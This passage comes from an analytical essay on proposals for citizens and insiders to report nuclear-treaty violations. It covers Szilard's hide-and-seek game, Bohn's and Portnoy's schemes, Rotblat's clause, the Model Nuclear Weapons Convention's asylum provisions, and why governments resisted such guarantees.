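Szilard thought that people would be just as likely to find bombs hidden outside the game as bombs hidden within it. He reasoned that the committees had a free hand and a strong incentive to hide them well, so the government could do no better on its own.

This is doubtful, because the government chooses the committees. If it means to cheat, it can assign mediocre people to the game and save its best hiders and caves for the real violation. Leaking is also less risky in the game. A committee member who tips off a cousin loses a bonus and might get a share of the reward, while a member of a real conspiracy who does the same risks prison or worse.

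Size has the opposite effect, because many more people know about a working enrichment hall than about a bomb that five people buried in a forest. But other nations would learn little from a game with stored bombs about how well the public would notice a laboratory or factory. The game better imitates a few warheads held back from a stockpile, and in that case its errors mostly favour the cheat.

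If real violations were half as easy to find as the ones in the example, each would have a 37.5 per cent chance of discovery in a year, and the chance of finding at least one of three would fall from 98 to about 76 per cent. These combined chances are right only if the three discoveries are independent, but one secret unit would probably hide all three weapons, using the same methods and the same small group of trusted people. In the extreme case, citizens find all three or none, so three violations are no easier to detect than one. The chance of detection is then 75 per cent at the game's rate and 37.5 per cent at half that rate.

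These lower figures might still deter a government. At 37.5 per cent a year, a single hidden weapon has about a 76 per cent chance of discovery within three years, if people keep looking and the yearly chance stays the same. But other nations should treat the rate from the game as roughly an upper limit for small hidden stores, whereas Szilard treated it as a direct measurement.

The game also has a loophole. A government could enter bombs it wants to keep and deposit honest envelopes for them. If citizens found one, the envelope would show that it was part of the game. Any bomb they didn't find would remain a working weapon that the government's rivals couldn't locate. The random checks would give other nations a rough idea of how many there were, but each power would still have a lawful hidden arsenal.

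Lewis Bohn's test of public vigilance avoids this. In his scheme, as Crawford and colleagues summarise it, the control organisation would occasionally introduce "dummy" violations to see whether people reported them. Dummies cannot explode, and the suspected government does not choose who hides them. But foreign officials would find it hard to build a convincing fake missile workshop in a police state without the police noticing, so dummies may be too easy to find.

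Szilard suggested using paid inspectors as well as volunteers. Once America had no military secrets left, it might let other nations employ American citizens as plainclothes inspectors without the government knowing their names. They would carry a badge that made them immune from arrest. To reassure Washington that they were not there to subvert the country, the Commission would disclose a few randomly chosen names each year, and the FBI could follow those inspectors. Paid inspectors would be less likely than the public to lose interest, but few governments would consider allowing legal spies a light demand.

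### Post, telephone, radio or office

A willing reporter still needs a way to reach the inspectorate. Melman suggested the ordinary post because the inspectorate could test it constantly. The inspectorate would publish an address in the capital and steadily send itself letters and packages from all over the country. Missing mail or signs of tampering would alert it. He also wanted to use the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives to design envelopes for the test mail.

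Test letters are very good at catching a censor who destroys mail at random. If a government destroyed one letter in a hundred, 300 test letters would give about a 95 per cent chance that at least one went missing, although the inspectorate would have to allow for ordinary losses. A clever censor would hold back mail from the town nearest the enrichment plant, or open everything and destroy only the letters with real accusations in them. So the inspectorate would have to make its test letters look real by posting them locally, in many different hands, with plausible accusations inside.

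The engineer also needs her letter to arrive without the police reading it. If they can open it, copy it, reseal it and send it on, the inspectorate will still receive her report, but the police will visit her. Tamper-evident envelopes therefore matter more to her than a count of missing mail, though even they reveal the problem only after the police have read the letter.

Bohn proposed telephone offices throughout each country, which Portnoy describes as a way to receive anonymous reports despite wiretapping. Police who tap the line can hear what the caller says, but they may not learn her name if she uses a telephone that they can't connect with her. An inspector can also ask her questions straight away, such as which building the machines are in and how many there are. Her voice, or any detail that only a few people know, might still identify her.

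Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, proposed the most ambitious design. He called on scientists to develop a two-way transistor radio, tuned to the inspectorate's wavelength, that every household would receive for free. Because everyone would have one, owning it would not show that someone was reporting violations. But the police can trace a transmitter while someone is using it, and a government can jam a wavelength it knows.

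Szilard's walk-in offices would allow a proper interview, but the police could see who went in just by watching the door. Melman's 1962 essay, as summarised by Crawford and colleagues, partly addresses this by suggesting that the inspectorate be connected with information centres and technical libraries that anyone could use, so that people would have an innocent reason to go in. Melman also wanted the staff to have diplomatic immunity so that they could protect people who reported violations and asked for protection.

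Some writers preferred to question people rather than wait for them to come forward. In a plan for a nuclear test ban, Bohn proposed that an international committee periodically question perhaps 100 top officials and scientists in each country that had, or might develop, nuclear weapons. Several of these schemes included lie detectors, if someone could make them reliable, but few governments seem likely to agree to that. Because everyone on the list must attend routine questioning, an appointment does not mark anybody as an informer, though the engineer is probably too junior to be on the list.

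### Portnoy's case for the post alone

Portnoy thought the offices, telephones, household radios and regular interrogations intruded on national sovereignty more than necessary, and probably more than governments would accept. The inspectorate needed a channel it could keep testing, and the international post already existed. If mail went missing or showed signs of tampering, the other parties could treat this as evidence of a violation.

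He also reduced what governments had to allow by requiring free communication only from the people to the inspectorate. The inspectorate would tell people which signs to look for, for example through advertisements in technical journals, but each government could veto its messages to prevent anyone from using them to spread an ideology.

Portnoy left out rewards and resettlement because a hostile government could block both. He thought the best way to make people willing to report was to convince them that the treaty served their country and themselves. National leaders would have to make that case, as in Szilard's broadcast.

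This is probably the least that a reporting scheme can require of a government, but it means that a government with a secret enrichment hall could veto the advertisement that describes what enrichment machines look like. The inspectorate would at least know about the veto and could ask for the reason. Portnoy's argument against asylum also doesn't support his whole conclusion, because other states could still promise asylum to an engineer who is already abroad, say at a conference, without making the treaty any more intrusive.

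Portnoy had in mind the 1971 negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit strategic weapons. Both countries were developing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Satellites could detect tests of these missiles but could not count the warheads on a deployed one. To count them, an inspector would have had to stand within a few feet of the missile, which neither side was likely to permit.

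Portnoy proposed a ban on both testing and deploying these missiles. Satellites and other national means would verify the test ban, and citizens' letters would add some assurance about deployment. Each side would plant test mail in the other's country. Staff borrowed from the United Nations would receive and sort the letters, and either government could raise a serious report at the talks. The scheme required no new organisation, and Portnoy hoped that a modest success would make larger ones possible. The agreements the talks produced in 1972 did not ban the missiles.

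### Anonymous and false reports

An address open to anyone will attract many reports, and most of them will be wrong. Portnoy expected some false reports from well-meaning people who were mistaken, and others from people trying to hide a violation by overwhelming the inspectorate with paperwork. He also worried that ambiguous reports could raise a steady series of alarms, causing international crises and eventually destroying the treaty. Rotblat agreed that a government might deliberately try to discredit the system. He compared the problem to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft, which cause disruption but are something societies have learned to handle.

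Governments can prevent some mistakes by making lawful weapons easy to recognise. In "The Voice of the Dolphins", every truck or railway car with a lawful rocket carries a team of international inspectors, so a citizen who sees a rocket without a team knows it is illegal. This works well for large objects in the open, but it would do little for the engineer, whose machines look much the same whether they are making fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

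Rotblat would have dealt with the rest by disregarding every anonymous report, checking the reporter's good faith before taking any action, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. He admitted that the matter needed more study. His rule on anonymity would reduce the number of reports, but it would also exclude people who have good reason to be afraid and make Bohn's telephone offices largely pointless. The rule also seems unnecessary when inspectors can check what is reported. If an unsigned letter includes the location of a hall and details of its power supply, they can look at satellite pictures without knowing who wrote it. They can ignore an unsigned letter that contains only a vague accusation against the ministry.

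Penalties for lying can be used to punish honest reporters if the accused government's courts decide who lied. That government will nearly always say that the report is a deliberate lie, so only the inspectorate or an international court could safely decide whether it is.

Portnoy complained that several supporters of the idea had noticed the problem of false reports but none had tried to solve it. He took his model from the European Commission of Human Rights, which handled complaints by individuals against their own governments. Between its founding in 1953 and September 1970, the Commission received more than 4,600 applications, about 270 a year. It rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the government concerned to comment, and about 150 more after hearing the government's side. Many of the remaining 53 raised the same issue, and about 18 cases went on to a court or a committee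 of ministers.

These figures show that a small institution can handle thousands of complaints without a diplomatic crisis over each one. They are weaker evidence that an inspectorate could judge reports accurately, because the Commission could reject many applications on legal grounds just by reading them, and the European Convention on Human Rights did not allow anonymous ones. A report about a hidden weapon raises a question of fact that the inspectorate often can't settle from its office.

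Sifting also leaves more false reports than one might expect. Suppose 10 out of 4,600 reports are true, and the first stage keeps 9 of those 10 and only 5 per cent of the false ones. It would pass on about 240 reports, 9 of them true. A government that had to answer all 240 would have some reason to complain.

Portnoy therefore wanted the first stage to use intelligence. The inspectorate would forward each report to a rival of the accused state, which would compare it with its own satellite pictures and what its spies had found. He hoped most reports would go no further. If serious concerns remained, the second stage would require the accused government to explain itself, perhaps with documents, and allow an inspection where necessary. The third stage would bring sanctions only if the government could not clear itself or refused to correct a violation.

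A rival has the means to check a report and a strong motive to take it seriously. But its intelligence service would receive a letter from the engineer, who has access to nuclear secrets, and might well try to recruit her, which would expose her to the charge of spying after all. The United Nations staff in Portnoy's scheme could reduce this risk by removing names and retyping the letters before passing them on, but he did not suggest it.

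Portnoy considered two objections that an accused government might raise. Forwarded reports might reveal lawful military secrets, and a rival that acted as judge might demand inspections to spy. He replied that the rival ought to be reasonable because both sides would want the treaty to last, but admitted that international politics does not regularly follow such logic. A rival might sincerely believe it needed an inspection to settle a report, while the accused government was just as sure that the only purpose was espionage. He concluded that citizens' reports should at first only supplement other methods of verification, and that governments should rely on them more as they gained experience in handling such reports together.

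## The narrower proposal: a reporting clause in a nuclear ban

Like Clark and Sohn, Joseph Rotblat wanted a binding guarantee, but he wanted it in a single treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He made the case in a journal article in 1992 and a book chapter in 1993. States would keep their armies and other weapons, and nobody would have to set up a world legislature first. Rotblat thought the reporting clause had a better chance on these terms than in the plans for general and complete disarmament.

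Rotblat's proposal still included some elements of world government. He wanted an agency under the United Nations to receive the reports, and he wanted the UN to have the means to enforce peace so that it could act independently. He also thought governments would have to abandon the idea that a state holds supreme power over everyone inside it. His example was the House of Commons, which had conceded that European Community law took precedence over British law. This is a precedent for a treaty that overrides national statutes, but the Community's members were democracies whose judges would apply its law against their own governments.

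### Why zero is harder to verify

Rotblat's argument depends on how many weapons a treaty allows. He thought instruments were already good enough to verify cuts down to a few per cent of the arsenals of the early 1990s. But other states can tolerate less error as arsenals shrink. Ten hidden warheads give a state a 2 per cent advantage if it and its rival each keep 500, but a monopoly if both are supposed to have none. Rotblat did not expect instruments to become good enough to verify a total ban, even if weapon designers helped to improve them, so he wanted people to report violations that the instruments missed.

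Instruments and reporters would probably tend to miss the same violations, because a store of warheads small enough to escape the instruments is also one that very few people know about. If each had a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation and their failures were independent, both would miss it only 1 per cent of the time. Since the failures probably aren't independent, the real figure is likely to be higher.

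Rotblat wanted a treaty clause requiring every member state to make reporting violations both a right and a civic duty under its national law. He expected less resistance to such laws than others did, since they would only reinforce a promise that each government had already made on its citizens' behalf. He suggested introducing the clause into every treaty negotiated from then on to find out whether states would accept it.

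He quoted Clark and Sohn's provision on asylum but did not include one in his own proposal. His proposal would protect people who report violations by ensuring that reporting was no longer a crime. That is valuable where courts can restrain the government, but it would do little for the engineer at the enrichment plant if her country's judges follow the ministry's instructions.

### The public and the professions

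Rotblat distinguished two ways people might expose a violation. By citizens' reporting he meant members of the public passing on what they happened to find out. He used "whistle blowing" more broadly than most people do, to include scientists and technologists keeping an organised watch on their own professions. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* bases the distinction on whether people work inside the nuclear complex or live outside it, where they might notice building work, shipments or damage to their surroundings. A farmer who sees lorries arriving at the hidden hall every night would report as a citizen, while the engineer would be a whistleblower.

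The professional watchdogs would keep a register of people with the relevant skills and note who had changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also look for university projects with no good justification, projects with more young engineers than their declared purpose needed, and bulk orders of certain equipment. Missing publications can reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and concluded that it had become secret.

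Rotblat expected such gaps to stand out more in a disarmed world. Weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California and Chelyabinsk in Russia would have closed or turned to other work, leaving no lawful military secrecy in nuclear science. This seems too optimistic, because enrichment companies would still have to keep their centrifuge designs secret, if only to stop other states from copying them.

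The register's large advantage is that compiling it takes very little courage. Someone can do it abroad from journals and conference programmes without breaking any secrecy law. It would produce grounds for suspicion more than evidence, though, since scientists also stop publishing when they fall ill or become managers. Rotblat thought the watchdogs could do this without appearing to spy on their colleagues, but I doubt many colleagues would agree. A hostile government could also use the register to work out who might talk.

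### Loyalty to mankind

Rotblat thought shame, as well as fear, would keep people from reporting violations. Children don't tell on their brothers and sisters, schools ostracise pupils who tell tales, and trade unionists may refuse to speak to a member who discloses unfair practices. He accepted that groups need loyalty to survive, but noted that bullies exploit that loyalty.

He answered that people have repeatedly added larger loyalties to smaller ones without giving the smaller ones up. Citizens still care about their families and towns, but loyalty to the nation comes first because the larger group can give its members greater security. Nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, so he thought people should develop a loyalty to mankind as well. Scientists could lead the way, since they already thought of themselves as part of a world community.

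Extending loyalty from nation to mankind is harder than Rotblat allowed. A nation can protect its citizens because it has police, courts and an army. Mankind has none of these, so an engineer who puts loyalty to mankind first gets security in return only if a treaty provides it. An appeal to that loyalty therefore can't replace a treaty guarantee of protection, and may not work without one.

Rotblat's examples of people punished for putting humanity first also show why a reporting clause needs clear limits. He named Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist sent into internal exile, Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who exposed Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, and the Rosenbergs, whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union. Sakharov was a political dissident. The Rosenberg case concerned secrets passed to a rival power, which a channel to an international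 inspectorate is supposed to make unnecessary. Only Vanunu resembles someone reporting a violation, but he went to a newspaper, and Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most governments would see a clause that covered all of these people as permitting espionage.

### Would a dictator sign and then silence everyone?

Rotblat argued that citizens' reporting could work even in a dictatorship, contrary to the common view. His example was Saddam Hussein's Iraq, in a scenario where the vast majority of states had already agreed to the ban. If Iraq refused to join, other states would take that as a declaration that it meant to acquire nuclear weapons and would respond with economic sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept the inspectorate's offices on its territory, where Iraqis could report violations. A few genuine reports would be enough to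 start an investigation. Rotblat added that even dictatorships were bound to have many scientists with a social conscience.

This is a fairly good answer to a dictator who refuses to sign, but a much weaker one to a dictator who signs and cheats, as Iraq had already done under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Heavy sanctions on states that stay out may even make the problem worse, because they give a dictator who wants the bomb a strong reason to sign.

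The claim that a few reports are enough depends on how many people know of the violation. Suppose fear leaves only one insider in a thousand willing to report, and each decides independently. With 2,000 insiders, the chance of at least one report is about 86 per cent. With 50 insiders, it is about 5 per cent. A dictator with a few stored bombs would need few insiders, so detection would be far from the near certainty that Rotblat thought a nuclear ban needed.

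As with Bohn's publicity rule, other states could at least check that a government had passed the law and opened the offices. But a government could do both and then jail one visitor on an unrelated charge, after which people might stop coming. Refuge abroad would have improved Rotblat's reply, at least for scientists who were already outside Iraq.

### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

A group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts restored refuge to the proposal in a complete draft treaty for abolishing nuclear weapons, the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. Costa Rica submitted it to the United Nations in 1997. The three organisations behind it, IALANA (lawyers), INESAP (engineers and scientists) and IPPNW (physicians), published a revised version with commentary in *Security and Survival* (1999). Costa Rica and Malaysia sent the UN a further revision, reproduced in full in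 the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives of Costa Rica* (2008). The two governments called it a work in progress and did not expect a real treaty to copy it exactly.

The 2007 text would eliminate nuclear weapons in five phases over about 15 years. The United States and Russia would cut their arsenals to 1,000 warheads each, then to 50, then to none. An Agency would verify the reductions with inspections, sensors, satellites and reports from citizens and non-governmental organisations.

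Every person must report violations to the Agency. The text defines a "person" to include companies and other legal bodies, so the duty would bind the firm that runs the enrichment plant as well as its engineer. This duty "takes precedence over any obligation not to disclose information" under national security laws or employment contracts, whereas Lewis Bohn's 1961 proposal left open which law should prevail. Governments must also publicise the convention's requirements and include them in the training of relevant staff, much as Bohn wanted.

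The domestic protections fill several of the gaps in Clark and Sohn's plan. The authorities may not arrest, prosecute or try anyone for giving the Agency information about a known or suspected violation. Employers may not discriminate against people for reporting a violation or for opposing a practice they suspect is one. A person who loses a domestic case because of a report can appeal to the Agency, whose decision is final.

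That right of appeal is a very large demand, because it puts an international body above every national court in such cases. Rotblat's narrower proposal covered fewer weapons, but a serious guarantee still required a body with authority over the state. The Agency would also have no police. If the government ignored its decision and kept the engineer in prison, the Agency would have to rely on the convention's general responses to non-compliance, which begin with consultation and end with sanctions or an appeal to the UN.

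Under the model, someone who took part in a violation may also escape punishment by confessing before the Agency hears of it from another source. This gives each member of a secret team a reason to report before the others do. But the Agency must consider how grave the violation was and whether its effects can be reversed, so the engineer would have to confess without knowing whether she would be exempt. People with the most important information might therefore be the least sure of leniency.

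The minister who gave her the order would face less risk than under Clark and Sohn's plan. The model makes individuals criminally responsible whatever their position, but their own state would normally try them. If that state was unable or unwilling to do so, it would have to surrender them to the International Criminal Court, but only for crimes within that court's jurisdiction, which do not include making or keeping nuclear weapons.

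### Asylum in every other member state

The model's most generous provision is asylum. If reporters are in danger where they live, they have "the right of asylum in all other States Parties". Every member except the one they are fleeing must therefore admit them, regardless of its ordinary immigration rules. Clark and Sohn's proposal would require the General Assembly to make regulations on asylum for reporters and their families. The model grants the right directly but does not mention families. The engineer could go to any of dozens of countries, but her husband and children would have to rely on each country's ordinary rules.

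The wording has some other gaps:

- The protections at home cover anyone who reports a "suspected" violation, but the asylum clause covers a person "reporting a violation". A government that did not want the engineer could argue that an honest mistake gave her no right to enter.
- The ban on prosecution covers reports to the Agency and to the National Authority, the office through which each government deals with the Agency. The asylum clause covers only reports to the Agency. Someone who trusted the office in her own capital first would have revealed herself to her government without gaining a right to leave for somewhere safe.
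- The text does not decide who judges whether she is in danger, or how she gets across the border.

The drafters also disagreed about whether to keep her report secret. They put square brackets around disputed or alternative text, including the rule that the Agency must keep reports confidential until someone faces formal charges and the proposal to pay for important information. Elsewhere, the convention requires the Agency to share what it learns through verification with all member states, subject to the convention's other provisions. Citizens' reports are part of the verification system, so without the bracketed rule, the engineer's government might claim a right to see her report.

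The words "in good faith" in the ban on prosecution are also in brackets. If negotiators kept them, a government could challenge the engineer's motives in court, but removing them would also give immunity to somebody who knowingly invented a violation. It is probably better to keep the words and let the Agency judge good faith, for the same reason that an accused government should not decide who lied.

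Costa Rica and Malaysia presented the model again in 2013, to a UN working group on nuclear disarmament. Their summary, in the UN General Assembly's *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2013), still included the duty to report and the right of asylum. So at least two governments were willing to publicly support the idea as a basis for discussion, although neither had nuclear weapons or a weapons programme that such reports could expose.

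### The "Rotblat clause" of 2017

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. About 130 states took part, none of them nuclear-armed. A UN working group that helped prepare for the negotiations had already listed citizen reporting among possible verification measures.

Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), three researchers at Princeton University, wanted the negotiators to go further. In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, they called for a "Rotblat clause", under which each state would pass laws that obliged all citizens to report possible prohibited activities and protected those who did. They thought reports would be especially important for exposing research and development. Satellite images reveal very little about computer modelling of warheads, for example, and such work could matter a great deal once the weapons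 were gone. Mian and colleagues cited a 1997 estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that former nuclear powers could build a dozen simple bombs in as little as a few months.

The clause was closer to Rotblat's proposal than to the model convention, because it required protection under national law and did not mention asylum. It would have given the engineer a legal defence at home but no right to live in another country.

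The researchers also proposed the idea to the conference in a working paper dated 22 June 2017. The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July. In *Global Nuke Ban Adopted at U.N*, Tabirian (2017) reported that 122 states voted for it, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The treaty has no Rotblat clause. The Princeton workshop report, by Mian, Glaser and Sara Al-Sayed, records that the negotiators did not agree to the proposal but gives no reason.

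Timing may be part of the explanation. The working paper came from outside government about two weeks before the vote, and a delegation had only that long to adopt the idea and win over the others. The negotiators were also putting off most decisions on verification. *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification* (Philippe and Mian, 2022) describes how the treaty leaves verifying disarmament to cooperation between the state concerned and an international authority that the parties will designate. Because the text did not yet say who would receive reports, a detailed rule on people who report violations would have been out of place.

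The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force on 22 January 2021 (NPT Briefing Book, 2026). It requires each party to prevent and punish prohibited activities by people under its jurisdiction, but not to protect anyone who reports those activities. A party could still pass its own reporting law, and the parties could add a protocol on verification.

Leaving out the clause had little immediate effect, because most people who could report nuclear weapons live in states that stayed out of the talks. Nearly all the states that took part already had inspection agreements with the IAEA. The clause mattered more as a precedent. Rotblat had wanted negotiators to put it into new treaties to see whether governments would accept it, and it is hard to imagine a more receptive group than 122 governments that had no nuclear weapons and wanted to ban them. Its omission is discouraging,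 but only weak evidence of firm opposition, because the proposal arrived so late.

### Verification by satellite

During the period when no treaty adopted the clause, the phrase "societal verification" gained another meaning. *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2015) still used it for citizens' reports, but many researchers now also use it for the work of universities and independent groups that study other countries' nuclear programmes through satellite pictures and public data.

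The Princeton workshop report traces this work to the 1980s, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, began publishing detailed reference books on nuclear arsenals. Companies started selling satellite images in the early 1990s, and in 1995 the United States released its spy-satellite pictures from the 1960s and early 1970s. By 1999 a researcher at Princeton was using such sources to study where Russia stored its warheads and how quickly it dismantled them. False American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in the early 2000s gave independent analysts another reason to check such claims themselves.

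This kind of verification needs no asylum clause, because an analyst in California who studies an enrichment plant on another continent breaks no secrecy agreement and has no reason to fear the plant's owners. Like Rotblat's register of scientists, it relies on open information. But Rotblat mainly wanted people to hold their own governments to the treaty, while most of these analysts monitor foreign governments.

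The workshop's organisers thought this was a serious problem. The money, skills and images are concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe. Analysts tend to look at countries that Western governments already distrust. Governments are often the largest buyers of commercial images, and the companies decide which other customers to accept. The organisers warned that the practice may increase mistrust between countries if citizens are not holding their own states to account. They also did not expect machine learning to remove the difficulty as the volume of data grows, because there are few good examples to train on and an adversary can plant misleading data.

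A satellite image may also show a new building with a large power supply, but not what the engineer knows, such as how far the machines inside enrich uranium or who ordered the work. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. Mian and colleagues describe archives of satellite images as a "time machine" for a site once someone has identified it. If the engineer supplied the location, inspectors could check older images to see when the hall was built and what arrived there. They could then question her government about the images without revealing that anyone had written to them.

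## Why states have refused

Governments have rarely had to defend their refusal in public, because they have almost never had to vote on a reporting clause. The negotiators who left the Rotblat clause out of the 2017 treaty gave no known reason. Most arguments against a treaty guarantee therefore come from Cold War writing by officials and scholars on secrecy and inspection. These arguments are stronger than supporters of a guarantee usually admit, though some are much weaker than others.

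### Who decides when to be disloyal

The most persistent criticism Portnoy faced was that no major power would let its citizens decide for themselves when disloyalty was required. A state with nuclear weapons relies on many thousands of people to keep quiet about work they may dislike. If each of them may speak whenever she believes a treaty requires it, the employee quickest to suspect a violation can reveal the state's secrets.

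A person who reports a violation may also be wrong about the law. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed it to develop and test space-based defences that used new technologies such as lasers. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating record and disagreed. An engineer on that programme could have reported a violation while her government, relying on its lawyers' opinion, denied one, both in good faith. Her report would then have leaked weapons research over a disagreement about how to interpret the treaty.

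Supporters can answer that the engineer only has to supply facts, and the inspectorate or a court decides what they mean. They can add that her government made the choice about loyalty when it signed the treaty. Some governments have accepted a similar idea in human-rights treaties. The supporters' answer is good if the permission covers only reports to the inspectorate, but it doesn't undo the leak if the engineer was mistaken.

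Secrecy laws show how much governments valued secrecy, but they are not a separate reason to refuse, because legislatures can amend them. Portnoy noted that both the United States and the Soviet Union severely punished people who disclosed national security information. The American Espionage Act of 1917, for example, makes it a crime to pass defence information to anyone "not entitled to receive it". But a treaty, or the law that puts it into effect, could entitle the inspectorate to receive evidence of violations.

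The Soviet Union was at least willing to make violations a crime. *Arms Inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) describes its June 1946 plan for controlling atomic energy. States would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty's entry into force and pass laws to punish violations within six months after that. The plan did not include a duty to inform an international agency, which Lewis Bohn later proposed alongside such laws. That duty would have meant that governments no longer controlled how violations were handled.

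### Lawful secrets

An insider's report can also expose lawful secrets, and this danger mattered most to the Soviet Union. Finkelstein thought that Soviet strength depended far more on secrecy than Western strength did, and that secrecy also supported the Communist system of government. In effect, the West was asking the Soviet Union to change its domestic system for the sake of disarmament. He quoted Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, who told the Geneva disarmament conference in 1962 that "Secrecy and disarmament are fundamentally incompatible."

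Soviet secrecy also hid a weakness. In September 1961, after Khrushchev had boasted for years about his rockets, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. If a Soviet engineer had revealed this a year or two earlier, American planners would have learned that a surprise attack might succeed. Portnoy cites Lincoln Bloomfield and Louis Henkin, among others, who argued that fear of such an attack was an important reason for Soviet secrecy. The fear was probably real. In October 1960 Khrushchev told Leo Szilard that he had ordered "rocket readiness" in response to reports of an American manoeuvre, and that the order was still in force.

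Americans also had industrial and commercial secrets to protect, and Finkelstein doubted that even an open society could easily accept inspection that might reveal them.

Portnoy replied that technology had made much of this concern outdated. By 1971 satellites could photograph missile launchers, and neither side could find the other's submarines, so knowing more about the enemy's forces would not make a first strike succeed. Deterrence even required some openness, because each side had to know roughly how the other could retaliate.

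This reply works well for 1971, when each side had well over a thousand missiles, but less well for 1960, when the Soviet Union had few and wanted people to think it had many. Deterrence also requires openness only about some things. A rival should know that a country's missile submarines exist and work, but the country becomes less safe if the rival learns where they are.

A guarantee could therefore exclude a short list of secrets, such as submarine patrol areas, launch codes and the details of weapon designs. The engineer would then have to separate what she may report from what she may not, and a prosecutor could claim she had chosen wrongly. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by asking people only for the place and the kind of activity, since its inspectors can collect technical details themselves. The treaty could also protect anyone who followed the inspectorate's instructions,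 so that she could cite them in her defence.

### Cover for spies

Khrushchev regarded even ordinary inspection as a cover for spying, and in 1960 he told Western leaders that control without disarmament was nothing but espionage. A reporting channel would give a rival intelligence service two more ways to spy. It could forge letters from local citizens accusing a factory it wanted to see, and then demand an inspection. Its officers could also pose as inspectors and ask a scientist for information, which she might hand over because she believed the treaty required it.

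The inspectorate can largely prevent the second trick by never approaching anybody. Under a one-way channel like Portnoy's, a scientist would know that any "inspector" who contacted her privately was a fraud. Planted letters are harder to stop, so inspectors would have to check them against other evidence before asking to visit a site. They could also keep a rival from choosing the inspection team or seeing everything it found.

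Szilard defended his plan for plainclothes inspectors by arguing that a spy serves a foreign government and himself, while an inspector whom America had agreed to admit would also serve America's interest in reassuring others. That is a fair moral distinction, but police who open a letter can see where it was sent, not the author's motives. A government could reasonably protect a report to the inspectorate and still prosecute someone for taking the same report to an embassy.

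A case from 1960 illustrates the difficulty. That summer, two mathematicians, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, disappeared from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. On 6 September the Soviet Union presented them at a news conference in Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960) reports that they accused their government of policies dangerous to world peace and objected to its flights over Soviet territory. They then described at length how the agency was organised and worked.

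An American official must have seen this as what a reporting clause would encourage. The two men had a complaint about a breach of international law, and they used it to justify revealing much more. A supporter of the clause could answer that an international channel for the complaint alone would have left them with no excuse for revealing the rest. But the channel might not have stopped them, because they also had personal reasons for wanting to become Soviet citizens.

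### Asylum as an invitation to leave

A government that keeps its people in by force has good reason to fear a promise of asylum. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961, when it built the Berlin Wall. The Soviet Union let few of its citizens emigrate, and Portnoy cited its policy when he doubted that anyone could protect a reporter's right to travel. In 1972 the Soviet government began charging emigrants for their higher education. A treaty that offered weapons scientists and their families a new life abroad would have tempted the people Moscow least wanted to lose, and they might have gone to work for a rival.

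An honest government would lose almost nobody if asylum were granted only for confirmed reports, but asylum on request would also let people leave by inventing violations. If 100,000 people work on a country's weapons, and one in a thousand makes a false report each year in order to get out, the country would lose 100 specialists a year. That is a small share of the workforce, but a secretive government would find it humiliating and dangerous.

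The treaty could make false reports less attractive by resettling people in neutral countries and barring them from weapons work there. Someone who mainly wanted a better-paid job in a rival's weapons programme would gain little. An engineer who reported a real violation would still be safe, and her government would find it harder to claim that she had changed sides.

The countries that would receive people who report violations have a different objection. They regard asylum as theirs to grant or refuse, and the UN's 1967 Declaration on Territorial Asylum leaves each state to judge the grounds for granting it. A 1977 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a binding asylum treaty. A government that admits a weapons scientist also has to find out whether she is a spy, support her family, and put up with the anger of the state she has accused.

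Such burdens justify screening people who report violations, but not refusing every promise in advance. Most states have already given up some of their discretion by accepting the rule of non-refoulement. The model convention would have required every member to open its borders, but a guarantee doesn't need that. A dozen willing countries with an agreed number of places might be enough, provided they were not all allies of the same great power.

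### Open and closed societies

Western governments could also object that their own citizens would report violations and Soviet citizens would not, so the United States would reassure its rival and receive almost no reassurance in return. Suppose other states think there is a 20 per cent chance that each superpower is cheating, and nobody sends false reports. If a violation in the United States has a 90 per cent chance of being reported within a year, a year without reports lowers the estimated chance of American cheating to about 2 per cent. If a violation in the Soviet Union has only a 10 per cent chance of being reported, a year without reports lowers the estimated chance of Soviet cheating to about 18 per cent.

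Moscow could dislike the same clause for the opposite reason. It might expect fewer reports than Washington, but each could do more damage because so little other information came out of the country. Both governments could therefore rationally believe they were getting the worse bargain.

Portnoy cites the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool for the contrary view that more people would report violations under an autocratic system than under a Western one. Portnoy better supports another reply, that a reporting clause would reduce American secrecy only slightly, while even one or two reports from the Soviet Union would be a great gain. An American government already found it hard to hide the deployment of new weapons, since evidence would appear in congressional debates, budget requests, procurement contracts and the press. This reply is weaker for secret research, which leaves fewer traces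 in public documents.

American scientists were not entirely free to speak either. In June 1960 a Senate subcommittee ordered the chemist Linus Pauling to name the people who had helped him circulate a petition against nuclear testing, which 11,021 scientists had signed. The Federation of American Scientists reported that he refused because he expected reprisals against them. Someone who revealed a secret weapons programme would have had more to fear than people who had only collected signatures, so the 90 per cent in the example may be far too high for the United States.

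### What the governments drafted instead

The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to needing a reporting clause in 1961 and 1962, when both officially wanted to abolish national armed forces. Their joint principles of September 1961 (reprinted in the United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations*, 1977) left verification to international inspectors and gave ordinary citizens no role.

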